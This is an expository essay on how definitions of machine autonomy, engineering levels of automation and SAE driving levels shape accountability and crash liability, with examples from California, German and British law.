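# Definitions of Machine Autonomy and Their Consequences for Accountability Rules

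## What autonomy means and why rules depend on it

Machine autonomy is, in the loosest sense, the ability of a machine to act without a person directing each step. Engineers, lawyers, diplomats and philosophers use the word for different properties. Some measure how much of a task the machine performs, others ask whether a person intervenes at a particular moment, and philosophers mostly reserve the word for beings that govern themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems and no general agreement on what either word means. Traffic rules, proposals for weapons treaties and rules on AI still attach duties to machines that count as autonomous. The definition therefore helps determine who is accountable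 for these machines, meaning who must explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences.

Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, uses Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software in a Model Y about 95% of the time, by his own estimate in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). On one trip the software took the car through neighbourhood streets and past a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked. The car would be very nearly autonomous if autonomy meant the share of the driving that the machine performs, but it does not meet California's definition. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, an autonomous vehicle must be capable of operating "without the active physical control or monitoring by a natural person", and Hashimi has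 to keep watching the road. He is therefore responsible for what the car does. He may not text at the wheel, and if the car runs a red light the violation is his. If a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel runs the same light, the police can send a notice to Waymo.

The product's name makes no difference to this. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission in February 2026 that its "Robotaxi" service used a Level 2 system. On the scale of the engineering body SAE International, Level 2 means that software steers and controls speed while a person supervises. In the same filing, Tesla argued that it should remain free to market the service as "driverless". InsideEVs' *Tesla Robotaxi Expands To San Francisco* reported that the permit Tesla held when the service opened in that city covered a "non-autonomous vehicle" with a driver.

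### The form of the rules

Rules of this kind share a form: if a system meets definition D, then person P owes duty O. In California, D is the definition of an autonomous vehicle, P is the manufacturer, and O includes getting a permit before testing on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes further requirements, including 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, since 1 July 2026 police officers have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a vehicle breaks a traffic law while driving itself, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Tesla has none of these duties with respect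 to Hashimi's car.

A definition can change accountability at every point in that formula. The most obvious effect is on scope, the set of systems to which the rule applies. If D is demanding enough, no system meets it and the rule imposes no duties on anyone. Taddeo and Blanchard give the example of the British definition of an autonomous system, which required a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". They judged in 2022 that no machine had this capacity or was likely to gain it soon, so a British promise not to acquire such weapons ruled out no weapon that anyone was building. That judgement looks less secure now that people give AI systems a broad goal and leave them to find the means, so a definition's scope can change without any change in its wording.

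The definition also determines what kind of human control the law requires. In California, a driver must supervise any software that falls outside the state's definition. If the software meets the definition, the manufacturer starts with a permit that requires a test driver in the seat, ready to take over at once. A later permit drops the test driver but requires operations-room staff who respond to emergency services within 30 seconds, an override that first responders can reach, and the means to direct a fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

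Autonomy also raises the question of who P is. On the California roads P changes from the driver to the manufacturer, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the reasoning that the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue more generally that regulation assumes whoever bears a duty both knows the risk and can control it, and that a machine that makes decisions and carries them out without human approval weakens that assumption. No obvious substitute has both the knowledge and the control either. The developer who built an AI model knows its failings but not what people will do with it, while the user knows the task but may not know the failings. There is also a deployer, often a smaller firm, which adapts the developer's model for a particular purpose before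 it reaches the user. Reed and colleagues would leave the regulated user primarily responsible and add duties for the others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems right, though it makes P a group whose members can blame one another.

### Properties that definitions turn on

The measure of autonomy most familiar to engineers is the share of functions a machine performs, and some of their scales have ten levels. Cruise control, for instance, takes over the speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The measure's weakness is that it ignores which functions are left to people. A machine can do 95% of the driving and still leave a person to handle the few seconds in which someone gets hurt.

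Many definitions are based instead on the absence of human intervention at a given step. When a bank's fraud filter blocks a card, nobody takes part in the blocking, although people wrote the filter and will hear any complaint. Similarly, the US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Whether a system meets such a definition depends on where the step begins. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that "selecting a target" can mean picking out an object during the mission or writing the description of suitable targets into the software beforehand. People always write that description, so if writing it counts as part of selection, no weapon selects its own targets.

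A machine can have a capability without using it, as a camera still has an automatic mode when its owner sets everything by hand. California's regulations define an "autonomous vehicle" by what the car is capable of or designed for, and use "autonomous mode" for the periods when the system is driving. The permit requirement depends on the capability, and the police notice depends on the mode. Under the regulations, having a person in a test vehicle to monitor it does not change its status. Two cars can therefore both have software steering and a person watching, while only one is legally autonomous because of what it is capable of or designed for.

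Those two cars differ partly in what their developers intend, since the regulations cover vehicles "designed with the goal of" reaching Level 3 or above, the levels at which the system performs the whole driving task. Stanford CIS (2021) saw the problem this raises for Tesla's software, which functions as driver assistance but is intended to become automated driving. The software falls outside the testing rules if judged by its current function, but might fall within them if judged by its intended one. The California DMV may rely on "any relevant information" in deciding such cases, including demonstrations and media sources, so a company's public statements about its plans for a product could in principle count as evidence.

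Unpredictability is another candidate for the defining feature of autonomy, as is the learning that often produces it. Identical phones, for example, can suggest different words after a year with different owners. NATO's glossary reserves "automated" for systems with predictable outcomes and allows that an autonomous system's course of action may be unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that every definition of autonomous weapons should mention the capacity to adapt, because a system that keeps learning in use is no longer the one its examiners tested. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failures usually depends on what someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took. A definition based on unpredictability therefore picks out the machines whose errors are hardest to blame on anyone, and a legislator who adopts it will need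 some duties that do not depend on foresight.

The most demanding definition of machine autonomy is self-government. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler says a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He contrasts this with a milder sense, in which people cede control to a machine in one domain, as they do with self-driving cars. Reed and colleagues draw a similar line for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. The user keeps "goal autonomy" and grants the agent "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means. A law that applied only to machines that set their own ultimate goals would miss nearly all the agents people now use, including those that cause harm by the means they choose.

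### Neighbouring terms

"Automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" are often used interchangeably. California, for example, defines an autonomous vehicle as one with an "automated driving system". Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish the three terms. An automatic device, such as a landmine, reacts to a trigger and has no goal. An automated one adjusts its actions to feedback, like a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees. An autonomous one can change its own internal state, and therefore its behaviour, without another agent's direct intervention. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which automates the vacuuming and is autonomous because it replaces its owner's directions about when and where to vacuum.

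The upper of these boundaries is the less reliable one. A washing machine also changes its internal state unaided when it goes from washing to rinsing, and few people would want a law on autonomous machines to cover it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds that Taddeo and Blanchard fail to draw the distinction adequately, and prefers a sliding scale from purely mechanical devices to full moral agents. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) would stop calling driving "autonomous" and call it only "automated". A sliding scale probably describes machines better than a sharp line does, but it fits poorly with a rule of the form "if D, then P owes O", because a manufacturer either needs a permit or does not. Someone has to choose the point on the scale where the duty begins, and that choice depends as much on which duties the rule should impose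 as on what the machines do.

Autonomy also differs from capability and from intelligence. Capability is what a machine can do, whether or not anyone lets it. A car that can park itself is capable of parking even if its owner never uses the feature. Intelligence is skill at solving problems. A chess program can be highly intelligent even if its owner has to start every game, while a simple robot lawnmower that runs each night is much less intelligent but more autonomous, in the sense of acting without intervention. Schraagen uses the example of the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles without any AI. He argues that adding AI to tell friend from foe would make them more intelligent but hardly more autonomous, whereas letting them switch themselves on would increase their autonomy. They already count as autonomous weapons under the American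 definition, but not under one that requires self-government, because they set no goals.

Three phrases describe a person's control over a machine. Someone in the loop must approve each action, as when a banking app holds a payment until the customer confirms it. Someone on the loop can watch and stop the machine, like a driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake. Someone out of the loop cannot intervene once the system has started, like a passenger when an airbag fires. An airbag is purely automatic, so a system that leaves people out of the loop is not necessarily autonomous in Taddeo and Blanchard's sense. They also hold that a machine can be fully autonomous and still operate under human control, because people choose whether to deploy it and which tasks to give it. France's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, by contrast, includes a total absence of human supervision.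 A law that requires human control effectively bans autonomous systems if autonomy means the absence of control, but can permit them if the two are separate.

Accountability, finally, is distinct from moral responsibility and from liability, as a case of food poisoning at a restaurant shows. The manager who has to explain the incident to a health inspector is accountable. The cook who knowingly served spoiled meat is morally responsible and deserves blame. The owner, who was abroad and did nothing wrong, may still be liable, which means having a legal duty to pay the customer. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that moral responsibility implies autonomy in the philosophers' strong sense, whereas a system can have technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. Calling a robotaxi autonomous is therefore no reason to blame it. California's police notice imposes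 accountability in the strict sense, because the manufacturer must respond and the DMV reviews the incident and can limit the company's fleet size, speed or area of operation when public safety requires it. Other people and other laws determine whether an engineer deserves blame for the red light and whether the company owes money to a pedestrian whom the car hit.

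## Levels of automation in engineering

Since at least the 1970s, engineers have graded how much of a task a machine performs. Their best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. No one could yet build a robot to do the whole job alone, but computers had become small and cheap enough to take over parts of it. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the list into the form that engineers usually quote. That version is roughly as follows, with a column added for the person's place in the loop.

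| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | in the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | in the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | in the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | on the loop |
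| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without involving the person | out of the loop |

Suppose the arm has to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed. At level 4 the computer highlights the nut it recommends, and the operator decides what to do. At level 5 the arm removes that nut once the operator presses a button. At level 6 it starts after, say, ten seconds unless the operator stops it. The computer is equally skilful at levels 5 and 6, but if the operator is looking at another screen, the arm goes ahead only at level 6. A rule that holds operators to account for every action they authorise would have to specify whether failing to stop the arm counts as authorising it.

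From level 7 upwards, the machine's share of the work hardly changes, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale therefore measures two things, control in its lower half and information in most of its upper half. An operator at level 9 may have to explain an event that the computer never reported. A legislator could fix this by requiring the computer to report every action, without giving the operator any more control.

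### Four stages instead of one

The ten levels describe only how someone chooses and starts an action. A computer can do a great deal before that point by collecting and interpreting readings. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation.

When a hospital patient's blood pressure drops at night, the first stage is the acquisition of information. Sensors measure pressure, pulse and temperature every few seconds, and an alarm alerts the nurse to the abnormal reading. In the analysis, software combines the readings with laboratory results and reports a probable blood infection. In the choice of an action, the software recommends an antibiotic and a dose. Finally, a pump carries out the action by delivering the drug into a vein at a steady rate.

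The hospital can set the level separately at each stage. It might let the sensors, the diagnosis and the pump run without approval at each step, but hold the choice of drug at level 4, so that a doctor sees one recommendation and has to order the treatment herself. The system then has a profile of high, high, low and high, which no single number can describe. If the patient receives ten times the right dose, an investigator can use the profile to check whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software misinterpreted the readings, the doctor ordered the wrong amount or the pump malfunctioned, each of which would direct the inquiry to different people.

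Because the model rates each stage separately, some systems can no longer be ranked against each other. A system with a higher level than another at every stage clearly has the higher "degree of automation", the term researchers use for levels and stages taken together. But one hospital might automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, while another leaves diagnosis to the doctor and has software recommend the treatment. Which hospital has automated more depends on how much a higher level of automation in analysis counts relative to a higher level in choosing, and the model does not specify this.

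### Adding the mission and the surroundings

Neither scheme accounts for how hard the task is. In the 2000s, a working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed this with the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which scores a machine on three axes: human independence (how little it needs an operator), mission complexity, and environmental difficulty, such as terrain, obstacles and weather. "Autonomy" in ALFUS therefore means roughly what a machine can accomplish by itself under given conditions, and the absence of human intervention is only one part of it.

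Switching from Sheridan and Verplank's scale to ALFUS can reverse which of two systems ranks as more autonomous. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a driverless train that shuttles between two airport terminals is at level 7 or above, because nobody approves its departures. A drone that searches a collapsed building but needs an operator's approval for each new route is at level 5. On ALFUS, using illustrative scores out of ten, the train might get 9 for human independence but 1 each for mission and environment, an average of 3.7. The drone might get 5, 8 and 9 on the same measures, an average of 7.3. A law for machines "above level 6" would cover only the train on the first scale and only the drone on the second.

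The ranking also depends on the weights. If human independence has weight *w* and the other two axes share the rest equally, the train scores 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) and the drone 5*w* + 8.5(1 − *w*). The train scores higher only when *w* exceeds about 0.65. The right value of *w* cannot be found by measuring either machine. A rule-maker who adopts a combined score therefore makes a policy choice about which kinds of difficulty matter, and would do better to make it openly.

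*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers, 2014) also has ten levels, based on whether the person or the robot senses, plans and acts. Some levels differ in who takes the initiative. At one level the person steps in on seeing a problem, and at the next the robot asks for help when it gets stuck. Before choosing a level, a designer should consider how critical the task is, who is accountable for it and how complex the surroundings are. A home robot might reasonably fetch a newspaper unsupervised but need approval to fetch medicine, even though the movements are identical. Accountability is one of the reasons for choosing a level in this framework, so a lawyer cannot simply infer who is accountable from the level chosen.

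### Whether levels predict human performance

Levels of automation would be more useful to rule-makers if they predicted how well people cope with a machine, especially when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment, with fully manual work at zero, and correlated the ranks with the results.

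More automation correlated with better performance while the machine worked (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also correlated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29), meaning a weaker grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They give the example of surgeons who use software to navigate inside a patient. The more the software does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be while it works, and the worse the consequences should be when it makes a mistake.

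The damage was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from software still has to think about the patient to pick a treatment. If the software picks the treatment too, she can sign the order without thinking about the patient. If the finding is right, regulators should focus more on whether software advises on the facts or on what to do than on whether it advises or acts, which is where most of them look first.

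However, the evidence for the harms of automation is thinner than the evidence for its benefits. Only about half of the experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and their results included both a perfect negative correlation and no effect. The finding on situation awareness only just reached statistical significance.

Most of the people in the experiments were also students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone else, and they tabulate those four separately. Airline pilots performed better with more automation. It made no difference to one group of military personnel, or to air traffic controllers on any measure. Another military group, who planned routes for simulated drones, did worse with more automation even in routine work. The table records no loss of awareness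 in any of the four studies. It gives a result for performance after a breakdown only for the controllers, and that result shows no loss. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex plants have little reason to rely on it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, trace their doubts to a long series of simulator studies that began in 1997. They then tested the prediction directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, using software that helped them run procedures on the pressure relief system. The software had three degrees of automation, and the crews also worked manually for comparison. During the test a valve failed to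 close. Crews with more automation dealt with it no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test the prediction, because a valve in the plant failed while the software that helped the crews kept working. One would expect working software to help people manage a broken valve. To test the prediction, the researchers would have had to make the software itself stop or recommend a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness, which showed whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew what the readings were. An operator may know that the valve's position matters and still wrongly believe that it is shut. The study had only eight crews in each condition, which makes a difference hard to detect, and it did not measure routine performance. When the researchers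 asked the operators whether more automation left them out of touch with the process, their answers followed the predicted pattern.

The first of these objections seems to rule out reading the experiment as a refutation. The complaint about students still stands, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the pattern holds for experts in real workplaces. The question was still unsettled in 2025. Johnson (2025) presents the trade-off as clear, citing the 2014 analysis. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, start from a more divided literature on drivers. Some studies had found that partial automation disturbed drivers' mental workload, while others had found that the workload was much the same as in manual driving.

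Even those who accept the trade-off do not think the level of automation alone determines the outcome. In slides for its engineering academy, NASA says that designers can reduce the problems by making the automation transparent, so that people can keep track of the situation. Operators of two machines at the same level may therefore be very differently prepared for a failure. A regulator can reasonably ask for practice in manual operation when a machine is highly automated, but would need a test with actual operators to know how they will cope with a failure.

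### Machine or team

A more basic objection is that a single level cannot describe a whole system, because the division of work between people and the computer changes from one phase of a mission to the next and looks different to a pilot than to her commander. A drone may hold its course for hours without help and then depend on people for every decision about a target. A single number would hide this. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board wanted designers to state which functions and responsibilities fall to people and which to the computer, for each phase and each position in the chain of command.

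Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that the usefulness of levels of automation is a myth. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner may be free to move around the whole house but still need help when it gets stuck on the fringe of a rug. Whether it manages without help depends on the rug and the owner as well as the robot, so they treat autonomy as a relation between a machine, a task and a situation. They also argue that machines create work for people as well as removing it, since somebody has to watch the machine and coordinate with it. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar point in 2000, writing that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

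Some users of complex machines reached the same conclusion from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had ranked cockpit automation in strict levels. Several abandoned the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order. Those airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

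The engineer David Kaber has defended levels of automation in the paper that opened a journal's special issue on the subject (EE World, *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber admits that experiments on levels give inconsistent results but would keep the scales because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. Kaber also cites their adoption by SAE International, whose levels of driving automation now appear in traffic rules. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly should not be used to design dangerous plants, however convenient it is, and that the lack of a replacement does not justify keeping it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a position between them and argues that a refined model can address some of Kaber's concerns.

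Schraagen summarises a better defence from Kaber, that levels of automation were never meant to measure autonomy. For Kaber, an autonomous agent must be able to keep functioning in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities is automated, so autonomy has no levels and "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. Under this test, the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns are automated weapons because they do not set their own goals. Kaber's reading also answers much of the team objection, because every level on Sheridan and Verplank's list already describes a person and a computer together. The defence works only for people who distinguish automation from autonomy, and a law that refers to "levels of autonomy" does not make that distinction.

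### What a level can tell a rule-maker

A level of automation specifies whether a person or a machine performs a particular function at a particular moment, and whether the person can intervene. An inspector can check these facts, and a rule can sensibly refer to them. For example, "a doctor must approve each change of dose" is a clearer requirement than "the system must not be autonomous".

The level of automation does not show who should answer for the result. Imagine two doctors who approve doses at level 5. One has ten minutes for each patient and can see the readings behind the recommendation. The other has ten seconds and sees only a button, because the hospital has cut the night staff and the supplier has left the readings off the screen. If both approve a fatal dose, the first doctor should have to explain the decision, but in the second case the hospital and the supplier should answer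 most of the questions. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Let Me Take Over* that a person's presence does not guarantee control, because the person may lack the information to influence the process or have no power over the parts that matter.

Accountability can also stay the same when the level of automation changes. A hospital may have to explain a wrong dose to a health inspector whether a nurse measured it by hand or a pump calculated it. The evidence the hospital needs depends on the level. It can ask the nurse what she did and why, but for the pump it needs a record of the readings, the calculation and any warning that somebody switched off.

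Records become more important when the level of automation varies during use. Methnani and colleagues favour machines that let people take over or hand back some functions as conditions change, and they want a trail that leads from a decision to at least one responsible person. The level on such a machine's certificate is little help in establishing who was doing what at the moment of an accident. An accountability rule would have to require a log of each handover and of what the person knew at the time.

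Some useful duties can be defined without reference to a level of automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, states that an automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and should report its own failures. This requirement applies to a simple alarm as well as to a machine that flies the aircraft. It makes it harder for a manufacturer to build a machine that leaves its operator unable to explain what happened when something goes wrong, though it does not establish who is to blame.

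## Driving automation levels and who is liable for a crash

When traffic laws refer to a level of automation, they usually mean one of the six in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, current edition April 2021). SAE International calls the levels technical rather than legal, although it expects them to help settle "questions of scope" in laws. It avoids the word "autonomous", partly because autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

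The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. The driver or the system must also handle the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or conditions become unsuitable. A driver can take over, or the vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather at up to 60 km/h.

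| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
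| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking is therefore at Level 0, and so is ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to the car ahead. The level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 1 later in the same trip. A higher level does not mean better technology. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

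### Who watches the road

A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes, while a Level 3 driver can stop watching and read a newspaper, even if the two cars handle the same stretch of motorway identically. The Level 3 driver still has to be "receptive", which means noticing a request to take over or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. After asking the driver to take over, a Level 3 system should keep driving for at least several seconds.

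SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively identify a level of automation, and holds that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is running is still the one who must be ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even if a test driver has to watch it constantly. But the manufacturer cannot choose any level it likes. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback is not at Level 4, even if it is advertised as such.

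Design intent is a sensible basis for telling drivers what their job is, because they need to know before they set off, but a poor one for deciding who is liable for a crash. A manufacturer could build a system that rarely needs help, call it Level 2 and leave the driver liable for every mistake. California has had difficulty classifying Tesla's software because the classification relies on intent. German and British law also consider the manufacturer's intent, but neither country lets a car drive itself on public roads without official approval.

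### German law

Germany has allowed Level 3 systems since 2017 and Level 4 systems since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act does not use SAE International's level numbers, and its terms are easy to confuse with SAE's. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), "highly or fully automated" driving in the Act covers only Level 3, whereas SAE uses "high" for Level 4 and "full" for Level 5. A government bill that reached parliament in February 2026 would replace the Act's phrase with "automated". It was still pending in late May.

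Under the Act, in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, anyone who switches on a Level 3 system counts as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. She must do so without delay if the system signals her to, or if obvious circumstances mean she should realise that it can no longer handle the driving. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the system can obey traffic rules, detect when a person needs to drive and give enough warning. The system must also comply with applicable international rules, such as the UN's, or have European type approval.

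In law, a Level 4 system is an "autonomous driving function" and does not require a driver. The vehicle may operate only in an area the authorities have approved. It must bring itself to a safe stop if it reaches the limits of that area, develops a fault or loses its radio link. A person called the Technical Supervision can switch it off from outside or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Here "autonomous" means that the vehicle has no driver and is not constantly monitored, though a person can still intervene.

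Compensation depends much less on these distinctions. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries and damage from its operation even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a fault in the car's own software. An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The law presumes that the driver of a Level 3 car is at fault, so she is also liable unless she can prove that she took proper care. This presumption does not apply to the Technical Supervision, which is liable only if it carelessly breaches its duties.

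These rules are in force but apply to few cars on German roads. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand. European type approval of Level 4 vehicles is limited to small series of up to 1,500 a year.

### British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of levels. A vehicle passes if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a particular feature and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The test draws almost the same line as the one between Levels 2 and 3, except that the government must judge whether the vehicle can do what its manufacturer intends,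 rather than rely on the intention alone.

39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the safety standard as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The authorisation must identify each feature that passes, how to switch it on and off, and where and in what circumstances it works. It must also state whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it. Without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

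The user-in-charge, the person in the driving seat, is immune from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as careless driving, but still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, which Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* describes as the body that put the vehicle forward for authorisation. This entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two. It has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test, and faces regulatory penalties if the vehicle drives badly.

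Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, the vehicle's insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that the 2024 Act builds on this arrangement.

Most of this is not yet available to drivers. The sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. Carrilho, in a summary updated in September 2026, still expected secondary legislation and gave 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Rules were also changing elsewhere. California introduced its police notices, and a 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation before running driverless commercial vehicles. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was drafting a global regulation for automated driving systems, a step towards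 common standards. German carmakers and their associations regard the lack of such standards as the main obstacle to selling Level 3 and 4 systems.

### One crash, four answers

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway at 90 km/h while the woman at the wheel reads. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. The car signals to her to take over, but four seconds and 100 metres later she has not touched the wheel, and the car hits the van and injures the man inside.

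If the system is at Level 2, she was driving throughout and should not have been reading. She is the obvious person to prosecute, and the van driver can claim against her. The manufacturer pays part of the damages only if a court finds something wrong with the product or with how the company sold it. The signal makes little difference to her liability, because she was supposed to see the van without it.

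If she was using a Level 3 system in Germany, she was allowed to read. The keeper's insurer pays the van driver regardless. Whether she is also liable, or guilty of causing injury by negligence, depends mainly on whether she should have reacted within four seconds. She can argue that the law entitles her to enough warning and that four seconds was too little. The prosecutor can argue that a receptive person would at least have braked, or that the van was so obvious that she should have acted before the signal. The Act does not specify a number of seconds, so a court has to decide afterwards how much warning was enough. The car has to record when the system was in use and when it signalled her to take over, which helps establish the timing but not whether her response was reasonable.

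A Level 4 vehicle operating under German law should have avoided the van or stopped by itself. Its occupant was a passenger, and SAE International would not count the signal as a request to intervene, since nothing depended on her response. The keeper is still liable for the injury. Investigators would ask whether the Technical Supervision ignored a warning and whether the manufacturer's system met the terms of its approval, but a criminal conviction would require proof that a particular person was negligent.

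Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, responsibility for a crash during a handover will depend on whether the transition period has ended. A feature that needs a user-in-charge must allow such a period, long enough for a person to prepare to take over, during which the vehicle continues to drive itself. If the crash happens within that period, the user-in-charge has not committed a driving offence, and the regulator pursues the authorised self-driving entity. If the period has expired, the user-in-charge is responsible as an ordinary driver, even without having touched the controls. The Act also protects a person who has just taken over in a bad situation and drives as well as one could reasonably expect. The insurer pays the crash victim if the vehicle was driving itself.

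The van driver's compensation is therefore fairly secure under both German and British law. The definition matters far more to the woman at the wheel, because it could decide whether she is convicted or never charged for the same four seconds. The British rule gives her more certainty than the German one because it fixes in advance when her responsibility begins. However, it treats her as ready to drive when the period ends, and some people who have been reading will not be ready by then.

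### Whether the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She writes about public perception rather than legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence official inquiries and the law.

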